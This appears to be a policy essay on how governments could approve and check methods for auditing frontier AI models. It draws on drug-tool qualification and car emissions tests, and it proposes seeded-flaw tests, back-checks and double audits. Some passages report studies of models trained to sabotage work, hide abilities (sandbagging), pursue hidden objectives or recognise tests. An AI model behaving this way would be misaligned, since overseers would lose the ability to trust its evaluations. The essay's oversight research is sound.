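The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves measuring methods as well as drugs. A method might be a blood protein used as an early sign of kidney damage, or a questionnaire about how heart-failure patients feel. If the FDA "qualifies" the tool for a stated purpose, any company can use it for that purpose without proving its value again. This is very similar to approving an evaluation method for AI.

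*Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025) examined the part of the programme that covers biomarkers (measurable biological signs such as the kidney protein). By July 2025 the FDA had accepted 61 projects but qualified only eight biomarkers, the latest in 2018. The FDA took a median of six months to review an initial letter, against a target of three. For projects submitted after it published its targets in 2020, the median was 13.4 months. Reviews of the detailed plan took a median of 14 months, at least twice the target.

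Slow reviews caused only part of the delay. After the FDA accepted the letter, applicants took a median of 32 months to develop and submit their plan, longer than the two reviews combined. Plans for surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for outcomes such as survival, took 47 months. By July 2025 the FDA hadn't qualified any surrogate endpoints through this programme. AI auditors use question sets about pathogens in a similar way, as a stand-in for a catastrophe that nobody can safely stage. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the queue for approving such tests but wouldn't produce the evidence needed to approve them.

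Questionnaires and other measures of how patients feel or function haven't done much better. Yang, Bousnina and colleagues (2025) found in *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?* that the FDA had qualified seven of 86 such measures by October 2024, after an average of six years. Nearly half of the reviews missed their deadlines. The FDA had turned down only one measure at the final stage, and many more were waiting than had failed. Even for the seven it qualified, the FDA specified "exploratory use" and asked for more work on how well they measured what they were supposed to.

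Most of the researchers behind these figures have an interest in faster approval. Yang and colleagues include employees of the drug company Genentech, and Collins and colleagues work for Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that wants dedicated funding for the programme. But the FDA's own counts are similar. *FDA Updates DDT Metrics* (Deo, 2026) reports that by 31 July 2026 the agency had qualified 22 tools, five of them in the previous 12 months, and had another 160 in development. At that rate, qualifying those 160 would take 32 years, although many applicants will presumably give up. However, three biomarkers qualified in 2025, after none for several years (FDA, 2026).

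The delays did less damage than one might infer from these numbers, because companies didn't have to wait for qualification to use a tool. Yang and colleagues found that the FDA had considered results from one heart-failure questionnaire in drug reviews since 2003 but didn't qualify it until 2020. The labels of three lung drugs included results from a questionnaire that the FDA had never qualified. Without qualification, though, a company has to defend the tool in each application.

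An AI law could also let licensed verifiers use unapproved tests and explain why, in which case a six-year delay in approving tests would be a nuisance. If the law allows only approved tests, the same delay could make audits useless.

### How European car tests became lax

Until 2017, European regulators measured a car's fuel use and emissions by running it on rollers in a laboratory for just under 20 minutes. The driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds with the air conditioning off and accelerated slowly, taking 26 seconds to reach 50 kilometres an hour.

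The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared the official results with fuel records from real drivers. New cars emitted about 8% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test in 2001, and about 39% more in 2017. Over the same period, the official average for new cars fell from about 170 grams per kilometre to about 119, a drop of 30%. Adjusted for the gap, the average fell from roughly 184 grams to 165, a drop of only 10%, so most of the official improvement did not occur on the road.

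The test's pattern of speeds hadn't changed, but carmakers had become better at exploiting the test, mostly within the rules. They could charge the battery fully beforehand, so the engine had less work, and measure the car's resistance to rolling with carefully chosen tyres. Some new technology also saved more fuel in the laboratory than on the road. An engine that switches off when the car stops saves a lot of fuel in a test with long stops, but less on a motorway.

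Some carmakers went further. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million diesel cars contained software that could recognise a laboratory test and reduce nitrogen oxide emissions during it. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, whereas an AI model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

Europe responded with a more demanding laboratory test and a second test on real roads. But in October 2015, weeks after the scandal broke, national governments agreed to let new diesel cars emit up to 2.1 times the nitrogen oxide limit on the road at first, and 1.5 times later. Part of this allowance was for errors in portable measuring equipment, but it was still a generous concession to the industry. In 2024 the European Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 still emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the new laboratory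 test.

The same could happen with AI safeguards. Suppose a developer knows roughly what questions an approved test contains and trains its filters on similar ones. The filters might block 99% of the dangerous requests in the test but only 80% of those that real attackers invent. Officials would see scores improve each year and conclude that the models were getting safer. Preparation serves the public when it leads a developer to fix a real weakness before an audit. It becomes a problem when the score improves much more than the safeguards do.

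### How quickly could an AI test go out of date?

Models are changing much faster than cars or drugs. METR measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a government approved a test for a year, time horizons would grow roughly tenfold before the approval expired. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so a tenfold increase would take them from about three working days to about seven working weeks.

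| Length of delay or approval | Growth in time horizon, if the trend continues |
|---|---|
| 11 weeks, the length of METR's study at Anthropic | 1.6 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |
| 19 months, OpenSSL's wait for its certificate | 39 times |
| Three years, the licence period in the June draft of the FRONTIER Act | 1,000 times |

The trend may not continue for three years, so the last row is more a warning about long approvals than a forecast. The one-year figure is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with different assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which implies that time horizons grow by a factor of between 8 and 13 a year. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one plausible error could raise or lower them by a factor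 of 2.3.

Growth is also harder to judge on tasks without clear answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. That is rapid progress, but an agent that fails more than half of these tasks is far from a 27-hour horizon on them.

More importantly, the time horizon measures how models change, which is only an indirect measure of how tests become outdated. A trial with volunteers doesn't become a bad design when models improve, although someone has to repeat it with the new model. Methods for checking whether a company kept its records properly hardly become outdated at all. A list of known tricks for getting past safeguards could be out of date as soon as somebody invents a better trick, even if no new model has appeared.

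A test made up of tasks becomes outdated when models can complete nearly all of them. Suppose the longest task in an approved hacking test takes a person 16 hours. A model with a four-hour horizon will fail many of the longer tasks, but models with horizons of 100 and 1,000 hours may both complete nearly everything, so the test can't show that one is far more dangerous than the other. An auditor who treats any score above 90% as a fail will then reject both, even if the weaker one is acceptable. An auditor who compares scores to see whether danger is rising will miss the large increase from one model to the other.

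A test can become outdated soon after it is approved. METR expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded set as "nearly saturated". Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains how this affected the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. An official who had approved the set in January would have needed to reconsider within weeks.

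For now, AI is making tests obsolete faster than it can help write new ones, so people have to write the replacements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

### Would a shortage of verifiers work like a ban?

The newsletter Amuse on X argues that the FRONTIER Act could keep AI companies out of the market if few verifiers got licences. It compares the Act to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so no bridge can open even though bridges are not banned.

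The comparison is a little unfair to the bill. As the newsletter acknowledges, only developers large enough for the bill's top tier would need a licensed verifier, so a start-up with 12 engineers would not need one. The assessments would be continuous, and developers would not have to wait for a favourable report before releasing a model. A slow verifier therefore wouldn't stop a release, although a late report would be bad for safety.

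However, a flaw in the U.S. House of Representatives text could make a shortage of verifiers very expensive for developers. The duty to hire a verifier would begin for every top-tier developer one year after the government first licensed a verifier with room for a client. Suppose that verifier could take on only two of five developers, and no other verifier was licensed. The other three developers would be breaking the law, and the bill's section on verifiers makes no exception for a developer that tries to hire one and fails. The maximum fine of $1 million a day would come to $365 million a year, or about 11% of the average yearly AI spending of a developer that only just reached the top tier. A court might not impose the maximum, but Congress shouldn't rely on that. It could instead excuse any developer that had applied to every licensed verifier, or have the duty begin only when there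 was enough capacity for everyone.

The amount of work looks manageable. METR's study of one chapter of Anthropic's risk report took four researchers 11 weeks, or 44 person-weeks. If a full assessment needed four studies of that size, twice a year, at five developers, it would take 1,760 person-weeks, or about 40 people working full time. Laboratory trials and hacking tests would require many more people, and Stein and colleagues estimated that a public auditing body would need hundreds. Either number is small for an industry with this much money, but it would be difficult to find people with the right skills who don't already work for a developer.

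Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, expects licensing to draw specialists out of AI companies, insurers and government institutes. That could happen if the work is steady and well paid, but applicants can't be sure of either until they know how hard it is to get a licence. The bill's licensing provisions set no deadline for deciding on applications, so a new verifier might have to pay a team for a year before it could legally take its first client.

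Amuse on X suggests requiring the government to publish waiting times and give written reasons for refusing an applicant. It also suggests that Congress consider letting a developer take valid evidence from one verifier to another, so that changing verifiers doesn't mean repeating a year of work. The first two measures would take little effort and would help expose an official who delays to avoid a decision. Portable evidence is riskier because a developer could carry over only the reassuring results, so the old verifier should send the whole file directly to the new one.

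### Doing only what the law requires

Matt O'Shaughnessy warns that organisations do the minimum to satisfy a legal duty. His warning applies especially to approved methods, because once a method is approved, everyone knows exactly what the minimum is. If an approved plan requires 500 volunteers, few verifiers will pay for 800.

But a minimum also raises the effort of companies that were doing less. Suppose one developer now spends 1,000 hours on outside testing and another spends 200. If a law requires 500 and both do exactly that, total testing falls from 1,200 hours to 1,000, but the less careful developer does two and a half times as much as before. That could easily be worthwhile, since one dangerous model is enough to cause a catastrophe. A government could limit the drop in testing by treating the approved method as a minimum and publishing how far each developer went beyond it.

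Voluntary testing can be half-hearted too. Jefferson Public Radio reports that California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan worries companies will test models for show, to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work.

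In Gujarat's pollution audits, false reports fell by about 80% when researchers changed the auditors' incentives, while plants remained legally required to hire an auditor. This suggests that legal compulsion doesn't by itself determine whether audits are accurate. O'Shaughnessy's warning therefore supports designing the incentives carefully, but it is a weak reason to leave audits voluntary.

### Keeping approved methods up to date

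The cryptography programme tried to shorten its queue with provisional approval. In June 2024 it began issuing certificates after a less rigorous review, and these lasted two years instead of the usual five, according to *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* by atsec, a testing laboratory. *FIPS 140 validation*, a notice from the California state agency HCAI, explains that companies could still choose to wait for the full review. Later that year, atsec wrote that the queue was much shorter, but the long waits that ABI Research describes suggest the problem persisted.

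If officials review methods more quickly and less carefully, they will approve more bad ones. An AI regulator could limit the harm by restricting what a provisional test can decide. If a new test shows that a model can break into a hospital's network, the finding matters whether or not an official has approved the test. If the test finds no such ability, the model could still have it, because a weak test would miss it. Verifiers should therefore be free to add a new test immediately, but not to clear a model based on it until officials have finished their review.

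An alarming result from a provisional test should lead to more investigation instead of an automatic fail. If the old and new tests each wrongly fail 16% of acceptable models, and their mistakes are independent, rejecting every model that fails either test would wrongly reject 29% of acceptable models.

Expiry dates force officials to reconsider old methods only if expiry has consequences. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the cryptography programme moved all certificates under FIPS 140-2, an older version of its standard, to a "historical" list on 21 September 2026. By then NIST had been accepting modules under the new version for six years, and agencies can still use the old modules in existing systems. This long transition was a sensible way to avoid shutting down working systems, but an AI test kept in use for six years after its replacement arrived would no longer be useful.

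Shorter approvals mean more reviews. Suppose five verifiers each use 40 tests, every approval lasts a year, and each renewal takes ten days of staff time. The government would need about nine full-time reviewers for renewals alone. It would be more efficient to let each approval lapse when an event makes the test unreliable, such as a leading model completing 90% of its tasks. Brundage and colleagues propose the same rule for audit findings. This would also be less drastic than the FRONTIER Act's remedy for obsolete methods, which is to revoke the verifier's whole licence. Officials might put off such a severe penalty.

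Like Fathom, King praises the bill for keeping testing methods out of the statute, arguing that technical criteria written into law now would soon be wrong. This approach has an advantage over a law that lists tests, but a licence can also keep an outdated method in use if the verifier needs new approval for each update. The bill doesn't specify whether it does.

The regulations could let a verifier adopt a change 14 days after notifying the government, unless an official objected. On METR's trend, time horizons would grow by only about 9% in that time. Verifiers should be able to use this quick route to add tests, make more attempts or give the model better tools. They should have to wait for a full review before dropping a test or relaxing a threshold, because otherwise they could weaken their methods a little every fortnight if officials were too busy to object.

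The bill's protection against lawsuits also discourages change, because it is strongest for verifiers that follow the government's recommendations. Using an old test that the government has recommended is therefore legally safer than replacing it with a better one. Congress could remove this incentive by giving the same protection to verifiers that announce a new test in advance and explain why it is better.

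Secret questions make audits harder to prepare for. The government could approve the rules for writing and scoring questions, and the verifier could use a different set each time. But a developer that runs the model on its own computers can record the questions, so every audit uses some up. A verifier with 2,000 questions that uses 200 per audit and does ten audits a year would run out after one year. If those audits were split evenly among five developers that didn't share what they learned, the verifier could reuse questions between developers, and the supply would last five years. Secrecy wouldn't have stopped Volkswagen, though, because its software detected laboratory conditions, not specific test details. Auditors also need to examine how models behave in ordinary use, as the road tests do for cars.

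The government could also approve methods by their performance. As with the air-pollution reference method, officials would only have to check whether a new method gave the right answers, not understand how it worked. They could give a verifier several models whose dangers they already knew and approve any method that found enough of those dangers. This could be quick, and it would leave verifiers free to invent better methods. But these models would mostly be old, so a method could do well on them and still miss a newer model's hidden dangers. Verifiers might also start preparing for the approval test, as carmakers did, so officials would have to keep changing the models.

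## How to tell whether approval is too strict or too lax

The pass rate can't settle whether approval is too strict or too lax, because it depends on the models as much as on the audits. Once a government approves audit methods, companies will say the audits fail too many models, and critics will say they pass too many. Both sides will probably cite the pass rate, because it's the easiest figure to count.

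### One pass rate, three unknowns

Call a model safe if its catastrophic risk is acceptable and unsafe if it isn't. Let *u* be the share of models that are unsafe, *c* the share of unsafe models that the audits catch, and *s* the share of safe models that they clear. Then:

pass rate = (1 − u) × s + u × (1 − c)

A strict system and a lax one can have the same pass rate. For example, 20% of models might be unsafe under a strict system whose audits catch 90% of the unsafe models but clear only 60% of the safe ones, giving a pass rate of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 50%. Under a lax system, 60% of models might be unsafe, with audits that catch 70% of the unsafe models and clear 80% of the safe ones, giving a pass rate of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3, which is also 50%.

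| Out of 100 models | Safe and passed | Unsafe and passed | Safe and failed | Unsafe and failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict system | 48 | 2 | 32 | 18 |
| Lax system | 32 | 18 | 8 | 42 |

The pass rate doesn't show how many passes or failures are mistakes. A model that passes in the lax system is nine times as likely to be unsafe as one that passes in the strict system, but nearly two-thirds of the models that fail in the strict system are safe.

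Changes in the pass rate are just as ambiguous. If it rose from 50% to 55% in the strict system, developers might have halved the share of unsafe models to 10%, or the audits might be catching only 65% of unsafe models instead of 90%.

If an official can measure *c* and *s* some other way, the formula also works in reverse:

u = (s − pass rate) ÷ (s + c − 1)

This gives 20% for the strict system and 60% for the lax one. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The calculation needs a fairly large number of models, but it shows which figures a government should collect.

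### Years without a catastrophe

The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence that approval is strict enough. Suppose each system has 50 cleared models in use, and each unsafe one has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Under the lax system, with 18 unsafe models in use, the chance of a year without a catastrophe would still be 83%, compared with 98% under the strict system. If someone initially thought a country was equally likely to have either system, one such year should raise their estimate of the chance that it has the strict one to 54%. Five such years with the same models would raise it to only 69%, and in practice developers would have replaced the models long before then.

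Something other than the audits may also have kept people safe. With models as limited as those METR reviewed in October, even a very lax system would probably have a clean record.

One catastrophe would not prove that the audits were lax. The FRONTIER Act allows some risk in exchange for a model's benefits, and even the strict system passes two unsafe models out of every 100 it examines.

### Planted flaws and clean copies

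A seeded-flaw test measures both kinds of error directly. An official plants known flaws in some copies of a model, or in some safety files, and leaves others clean. Auditors then judge all of them without knowing which are which. The method is too lax if they miss many of the flaws, and too strict if they fail many of the clean copies. The test needs clean copies because without them an auditor could get a perfect score by failing everything.

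In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams of researchers investigate it. Anthropic reported that three of them found it. The teams had no clean model to examine, so the exercise couldn't measure how often they would have reported a hidden objective in a model that had none. Anthropic later built an automated agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours.

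A small experiment in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include harmless models. The researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations across the five models. A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly.

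The automated agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations correctly, but its overall summaries and average scores obscured them. The researcher found them by reading the worst-scoring conversations. A government that approved this test without the rule for interpreting it would have left out the most important part. The saboteurs were also fairly easy to catch, because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing.

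Judging whether approval is too strict or too lax is much harder when models hide their abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests. The auditors at first classified only one model correctly. They missed one of those two and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. When allowed to retrain the models, they classified two correctly. An approval system based on those methods would have been both too strict and too lax.

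Auditors will also have to judge research that developers submit as evidence of safety. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports 104 blind audits of such research. At one threshold, auditors raised a flag in 51% of audits of deliberately corrupted projects and 31% of audits of honest ones, which was not significantly better than guessing.

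### The choice of flaws affects the score

A government could make almost any auditor look good or bad by choosing which flaws to plant in test models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time when the agent used ordinary conversation, and 58% of the time when it used the best tool, which generated many varied prompts.

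But the results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the model to conceal it. Averaged across its tools, the agent succeeded 51% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group is most like a future model that becomes dangerous by accident. A government should therefore plant flaws in several ways and publish separate results for each, because a single average would mostly reflect the mix of methods it chose. *AuditBench* can't measure strictness, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent wasn't penalised for wrong guesses.

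False alarms were the main problem in a test on much simpler models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, added eight clean models, and had GPT-6 Astra audit each model three times. It found the flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models (96%), but it also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models.

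If any reported problem meant failure, the audits in Liu and Yang's data would wrongly fail clean models 88% of the time. A better rule would fail a model only if the first problem listed held up when someone checked it against the model. That would cut wrongful failures to 25% and catch the planted flaw in 94% of audits. The rule was chosen with hindsight, so a regulator would need to test it on new models, but the comparison shows that officials can sometimes make a method much less strict without making it much more lax.

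Clean copies may have flaws that nobody knows about, because every frontier model has unplanned faults. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), AI auditors looked for improper shortcuts in models' answers to science problems. Experts found that about 3% of the sampled problems were defective, and two of these had caused false alarms. An alarm about a clean copy might be correct, so officials should investigate each one before counting it as a false fail.

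Some validation studies don't test a method on systems with known defects. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried their assessment framework on two real systems and interviewed six experts about it. A study like this can show whether people find a procedure usable and whether it uncovers problems, but not what share of problems it misses, because nobody knows how many the systems had.

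### Skill and leniency

An auditor who knows about a seeded test will probably work harder than usual. An announced test therefore measures the auditor's ability rather than the quality of its usual work for paying clients. Gujarat's pollution auditors might well have passed such a test, because they could take accurate readings when they had a reason to.

To detect leniency, the official would have to disguise the test as ordinary work, which would be difficult with a famous model but fairly easy with a safety file. With the developer's agreement, the official could remove the record of one failed experiment, or change a calculation so that a safeguard looked twice as effective, and keep a sealed note of the change. The official would reveal the flaw after the auditor reached a verdict but before anybody relied on the report. If auditors caught 90% of flaws in announced tests but only 50%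 in disguised ones, better methods would help little, and the government should change who chooses and pays the auditors.

Officials could also compare auditors' scores with the business they win. Suppose five developers each choose among three auditors. If they chose at random, the chance that all five would pick the auditor with the worst catch rate is 1 in 243. That result would be suspicious, though the auditor might be the cheapest or the only one with enough biologists.

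### How many trials are enough?

Suppose auditors examine 30 flawed models and miss none. If their true miss rate is *m* and the trials are independent, the chance of missing none is (1 − m)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 9.5%. The official can therefore say with 95% confidence only that auditors miss no more than about one flawed model in ten.

| Independent trials with no misses | Highest miss rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
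|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Treutlein and colleagues' experiment had only three saboteurs, so the top row applies to its perfect score. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates. The same arithmetic applies to false fails, so a government that wanted to limit both errors to 10% would also need at least 30 clean models. If each of those 60 audits took as much work as METR's 44-person-week study at Anthropic, the test would occupy about 60 people for a year. Shorter audits would take less work, but they would measure how auditors perform when rushed.

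In practice the trials won't be independent. Liu and Yang found that their three audits of each model always agreed on whether to report the planted flaw, so the second and third added no information about how often the auditor misses flaws. They adjusted for this with a standard formula:

effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is now the number in each group, and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Liu and Yang's 72 audits were in groups of three with a correlation of 1, so they counted as only 24 independent audits. The 95% confidence interval for their 96% success rate therefore ran from 80% to 99%.

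With frontier AI, the models would be grouped by developer. A government might plant flaws in 30 models, six from each of five developers. If results for the same developer had a correlation of 0.5, the 30 trials would give about as much information as nine independent ones. Even if the audit missed none of the flaws, its true miss rate could be as high as 30%. Making more copies of each model wouldn't help much, because the copies would share the same training data and tendencies. Sheshadri and colleagues had 56 models, but those in their main results all came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B.

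Different developers' models can be similar too, because companies train on much of the same public text and copy one another's techniques. A way of hiding abilities that fools an auditor at one company might therefore work at all five. Officials could gather more evidence by testing for several years, but the early results would be about models no longer in use.

Rejecting a bad method takes less evidence than approving a good one. If an auditor misses 12 of 20 planted flaws, an official can refuse to approve its method for ruling out similar flaws in models without waiting for another 200 trials.

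### Two auditors, one model

In a blind double audit, two auditors examine the same model without seeing each other's work. Nobody has to plant flaws in the model, and any difference between the verdicts must come from the auditors, since the model is the same.

An official can learn little about whether approval is too strict or too lax from how often two auditors disagree. If their mistakes are independent, they would disagree about 42% of models in the strict system and 38% in the lax one. The official would need more than 1,000 double audits to tell those figures apart reliably.

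Checking which auditor is more lenient is much more useful. Suppose two auditors test each of 20 models, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by lottery. They disagree about eight models, and in seven of those cases the chosen auditor passes the model while the assigned one fails it. If neither kind of auditor were generally more lenient, the chosen auditor would be the lenient one in at least seven of eight disagreements only 3.5% of the time. This would be good evidence that the developer was shopping for lenient auditors, unless the assigned auditors had failed models because they didn't understand the developer's systems. A seeded-flaw test of both groups would help to rule that out.

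Two auditors can agree and both be wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared ways of grading 2,160 task attempts by AI agents. An AI judge that graded the same attempt twice gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of attempts. An official who checked only the judge's consistency would have thought it very reliable.

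Some agreement is also due to chance. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, auditors based on Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude agreed on 92.5% of 300 solutions. The published statistics imply that they would have agreed on roughly 60% by chance, given how often each raised an alarm. Two auditors that each pass 95% of models at random will agree about 90% of the time.

The auditors should record their verdicts before they talk to each other. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends this for a proposed check on whether a company's staff understand research done by AI. The auditors should then compare notes, because a second audit can improve the verdict as well as measure the system. Shenoy and colleagues found that different auditors often caught different problems in the same project.

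### Random back-checks

A back-check can reveal much more than a double audit if the second examination is much better than the first. The second team might have three months instead of three weeks, or deeper access to the model. In the strict system, 4% of passes and 64% of fails are wrong, compared with 36% and 16% in the lax system. An official who back-checked ten passes and ten fails, and learned the truth about each, would expect to find at most one wrong pass and about six wrong fails in the strict system, and about four wrong passes and two wrong fails in the lax one. Twenty very good back-checks would therefore usually distinguish systems that hundreds of ordinary double audits could not.

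Officials should choose at random which verdicts to check. If they check only the reports that look suspicious, they will find more mistakes, but they won't know how common mistakes are in the rest. They need to check fails as well as passes. Gujarat's back-checks were mainly a defence against leniency, and a government that copied them by rechecking only cleared AI models would never find out whether it was too strict.

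Even a thorough back-check is better at finding false passes than false fails, because it is easier to show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Back-checks may therefore make an approval system look laxer than it is. Officials should record inconclusive cases separately instead of assuming the original verdict was right.

Finding no mistakes would also be hard to interpret. *Comprehension Audits* calculates that if 10% of the cases examined have a serious failing, it takes at least 22 audits to have a 90% chance of finding one. It also points out that when an audit finds nothing, the company might have no problems or the audit might be useless. Back-checks have the same weakness, so the second team should take seeded-flaw tests too.

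Developers have already published outside reviews of their safety reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe to be very low, and Anthropic released the report with one internal review and one by METR. This is a useful precedent for publishing disagreements. But reviewers who start from a finished report already know its conclusion, which may influence their own, and Anthropic didn't choose this report at random from a larger set.

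### Incidents and unnecessary restrictions

Governments can also count the incidents short of a catastrophe that occur after audits, such as a model breaking into a computer network or users getting past its filters. If a model that passed its audit fails in a way that an ordinary test should have found, the audit was probably too lax. If incidents cluster among models cleared by the auditor that developers most like to hire, a likely explanation is that developers are choosing that auditor for its leniency.

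Raw incident counts can mislead because popular models get more attention. A model with a billion users and 20 known incidents has one incident per 50 million users. Another with 50 million users and five incidents has one per 10 million, so its rate is five times as high. Companies that look harder for incidents will also find more, and a developer may have changed the model since the audit. Investigators should therefore work out whether the auditor could have found the fault in the version it examined.

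Officials can learn little about false fails from incidents, because when nobody can use a model, there is little evidence that it was harmless. To find false fails, they would have to review old restrictions. They could keep a copy of each restricted model and have a new team test it a year later with better methods. They could also look at what happened when another developer released a model with similar abilities and safeguards. If reviewers decided that 12 of 20 restrictions had been unnecessary, the methods would look too strict.

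A restriction may look too strict in hindsight because it worked. For example, restricting a model that is good at hacking may give hospitals six months to repair their software, and this may help explain why a similar model later causes no damage. Reviewers should ask whether the auditor's decision was reasonable given what people knew at the time. They should also separate restrictions that ended because the danger had been overestimated from those that ended because the developer fixed the model.

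If a review finds no unnecessary restrictions, approval may be too lax. An imperfect method that never restricts a harmless model may be failing to restrict some dangerous ones.

To detect developers shopping for lenient auditors, officials should look for restrictions that disappear when a developer changes auditors without changing the model. The new auditor might have corrected a mistake, so officials should back-check these cases first, but keep them out of the random sample.

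### What the laws would record

The FRONTIER Act would produce much of the information needed for these measurements but wouldn't require anyone to make them. With five top-tier developers, verifiers would write at least ten assessment reports a year. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, each report must describe its methods, the limits on the verifier's work and any deficiencies the verifier found. Reports don't have to give a pass or fail, so someone would have to define a pass before counting passes. Developers and verifiers must keep unredacted reports and supporting material for at least five years and show them to the Under Secretary on request. An official could therefore re-examine a 2028 assessment in 2031, using better methods and knowledge of how the model behaved in the meantime.

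The extra assessments that the Under Secretary could order come closest to a back-check, but the bill doesn't require random selection or blinding. It allows these orders when the Under Secretary considers them necessary, and a developer might argue that random selection doesn't show that a particular check is necessary. Congress could settle this by requiring random checks of a fixed share of reports. At the 20% rate used in Gujarat, officials who received ten reports a year would check only two, so they should instead check at least part of every report from a top-tier developer.

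From January 2028, the Under Secretary would also send Congress a yearly summary of serious safety incidents, anonymised and combined. Outsiders couldn't use the summary to link an incident to the verifier that had cleared the model, but the Under Secretary could do so using the original reports. The Government Accountability Office's yearly report on the market for verifiers might reveal conditions that encourage developers to shop for a lenient verifier, such as a verifier depending on a single client, but the bill doesn't require the office to compare verdicts.

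The best information on strictness would come from emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce would report to Congress at least twice a year on every order issued, renewed or withdrawn, and would have to state the basis for each withdrawal in writing. Those statements would help reviewers tell whether an order was withdrawn because the alarm was false or because the problem was fixed. However, the Secretary makes these decisions, so reviewers would learn little from them about whether verifiers were too strict.

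California will collect much less. Under the enacted law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each designated auditor must report annually to the state's Government Operations Agency and the legislature, with the first report due no sooner than 12 months after designation. The auditor must summarise its standards and methods, and describe changes to its application and to any governance or funding arrangements that affect its independence. It doesn't have to disclose how many audits it did, what it concluded or how often it was wrong. A change in funding might suggest a conflict of interest, but the state can't use these reports to measure either kind of error.

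Even if California collected audit verdicts, they would cover only companies that chose to be audited, because the law doesn't require audits. Developers who expect good results may be the most likely to volunteer, so a 95% pass rate could mean that the companies were careful or that the auditors were lenient.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent public analysis of the quality of audits. That work could start before any law passes. But the analysts would need unredacted reports, and the FRONTIER Act exempts the government's copies of audit reports and supporting material from freedom-of-information requests. Congress could let a few vetted researchers see this material under the same security rules that apply to verifiers.

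### Telling the explanations apart

No single measurement is enough, because the same result can have several causes. If back-checks overturn many passes, for example, the methods might be weak or outdated, the auditors might be too lenient with their clients, or developers might have trained their models specifically to pass the tests.

| Explanation | Seeded-flaw tests | Random back-checks | Assigned auditors, compared with chosen ones |
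|---|---|---|---|
| The audits are accurate | Auditors catch most flaws and clear most clean copies | Few verdicts change | They reach similar verdicts |
| The approved methods are too lax | Auditors miss many flaws, even in announced tests | Many passes are wrong | They reach similar verdicts if they use the same methods |
| The approved methods are too strict | Auditors catch most flaws but fail many clean copies | Many fails are wrong | They reach similar verdicts if they use the same methods |
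| The methods can't tell safe models from unsafe ones | Auditors miss many flaws and fail many clean copies | Many passes and fails are wrong | They often disagree, in both directions |
| Developers choose the most lenient auditors | The auditors with the most clients miss the most flaws | Wrong passes cluster among those auditors | They fail more models |
| Auditors go easy on paying clients | Auditors catch flaws in announced tests but miss them in disguised ones | Many passes are wrong | They fail more models |
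| The methods are out of date | Auditors catch old kinds of flaw but miss new ones | Mistakes cluster among the newest models | They reach similar verdicts if they use the same methods |
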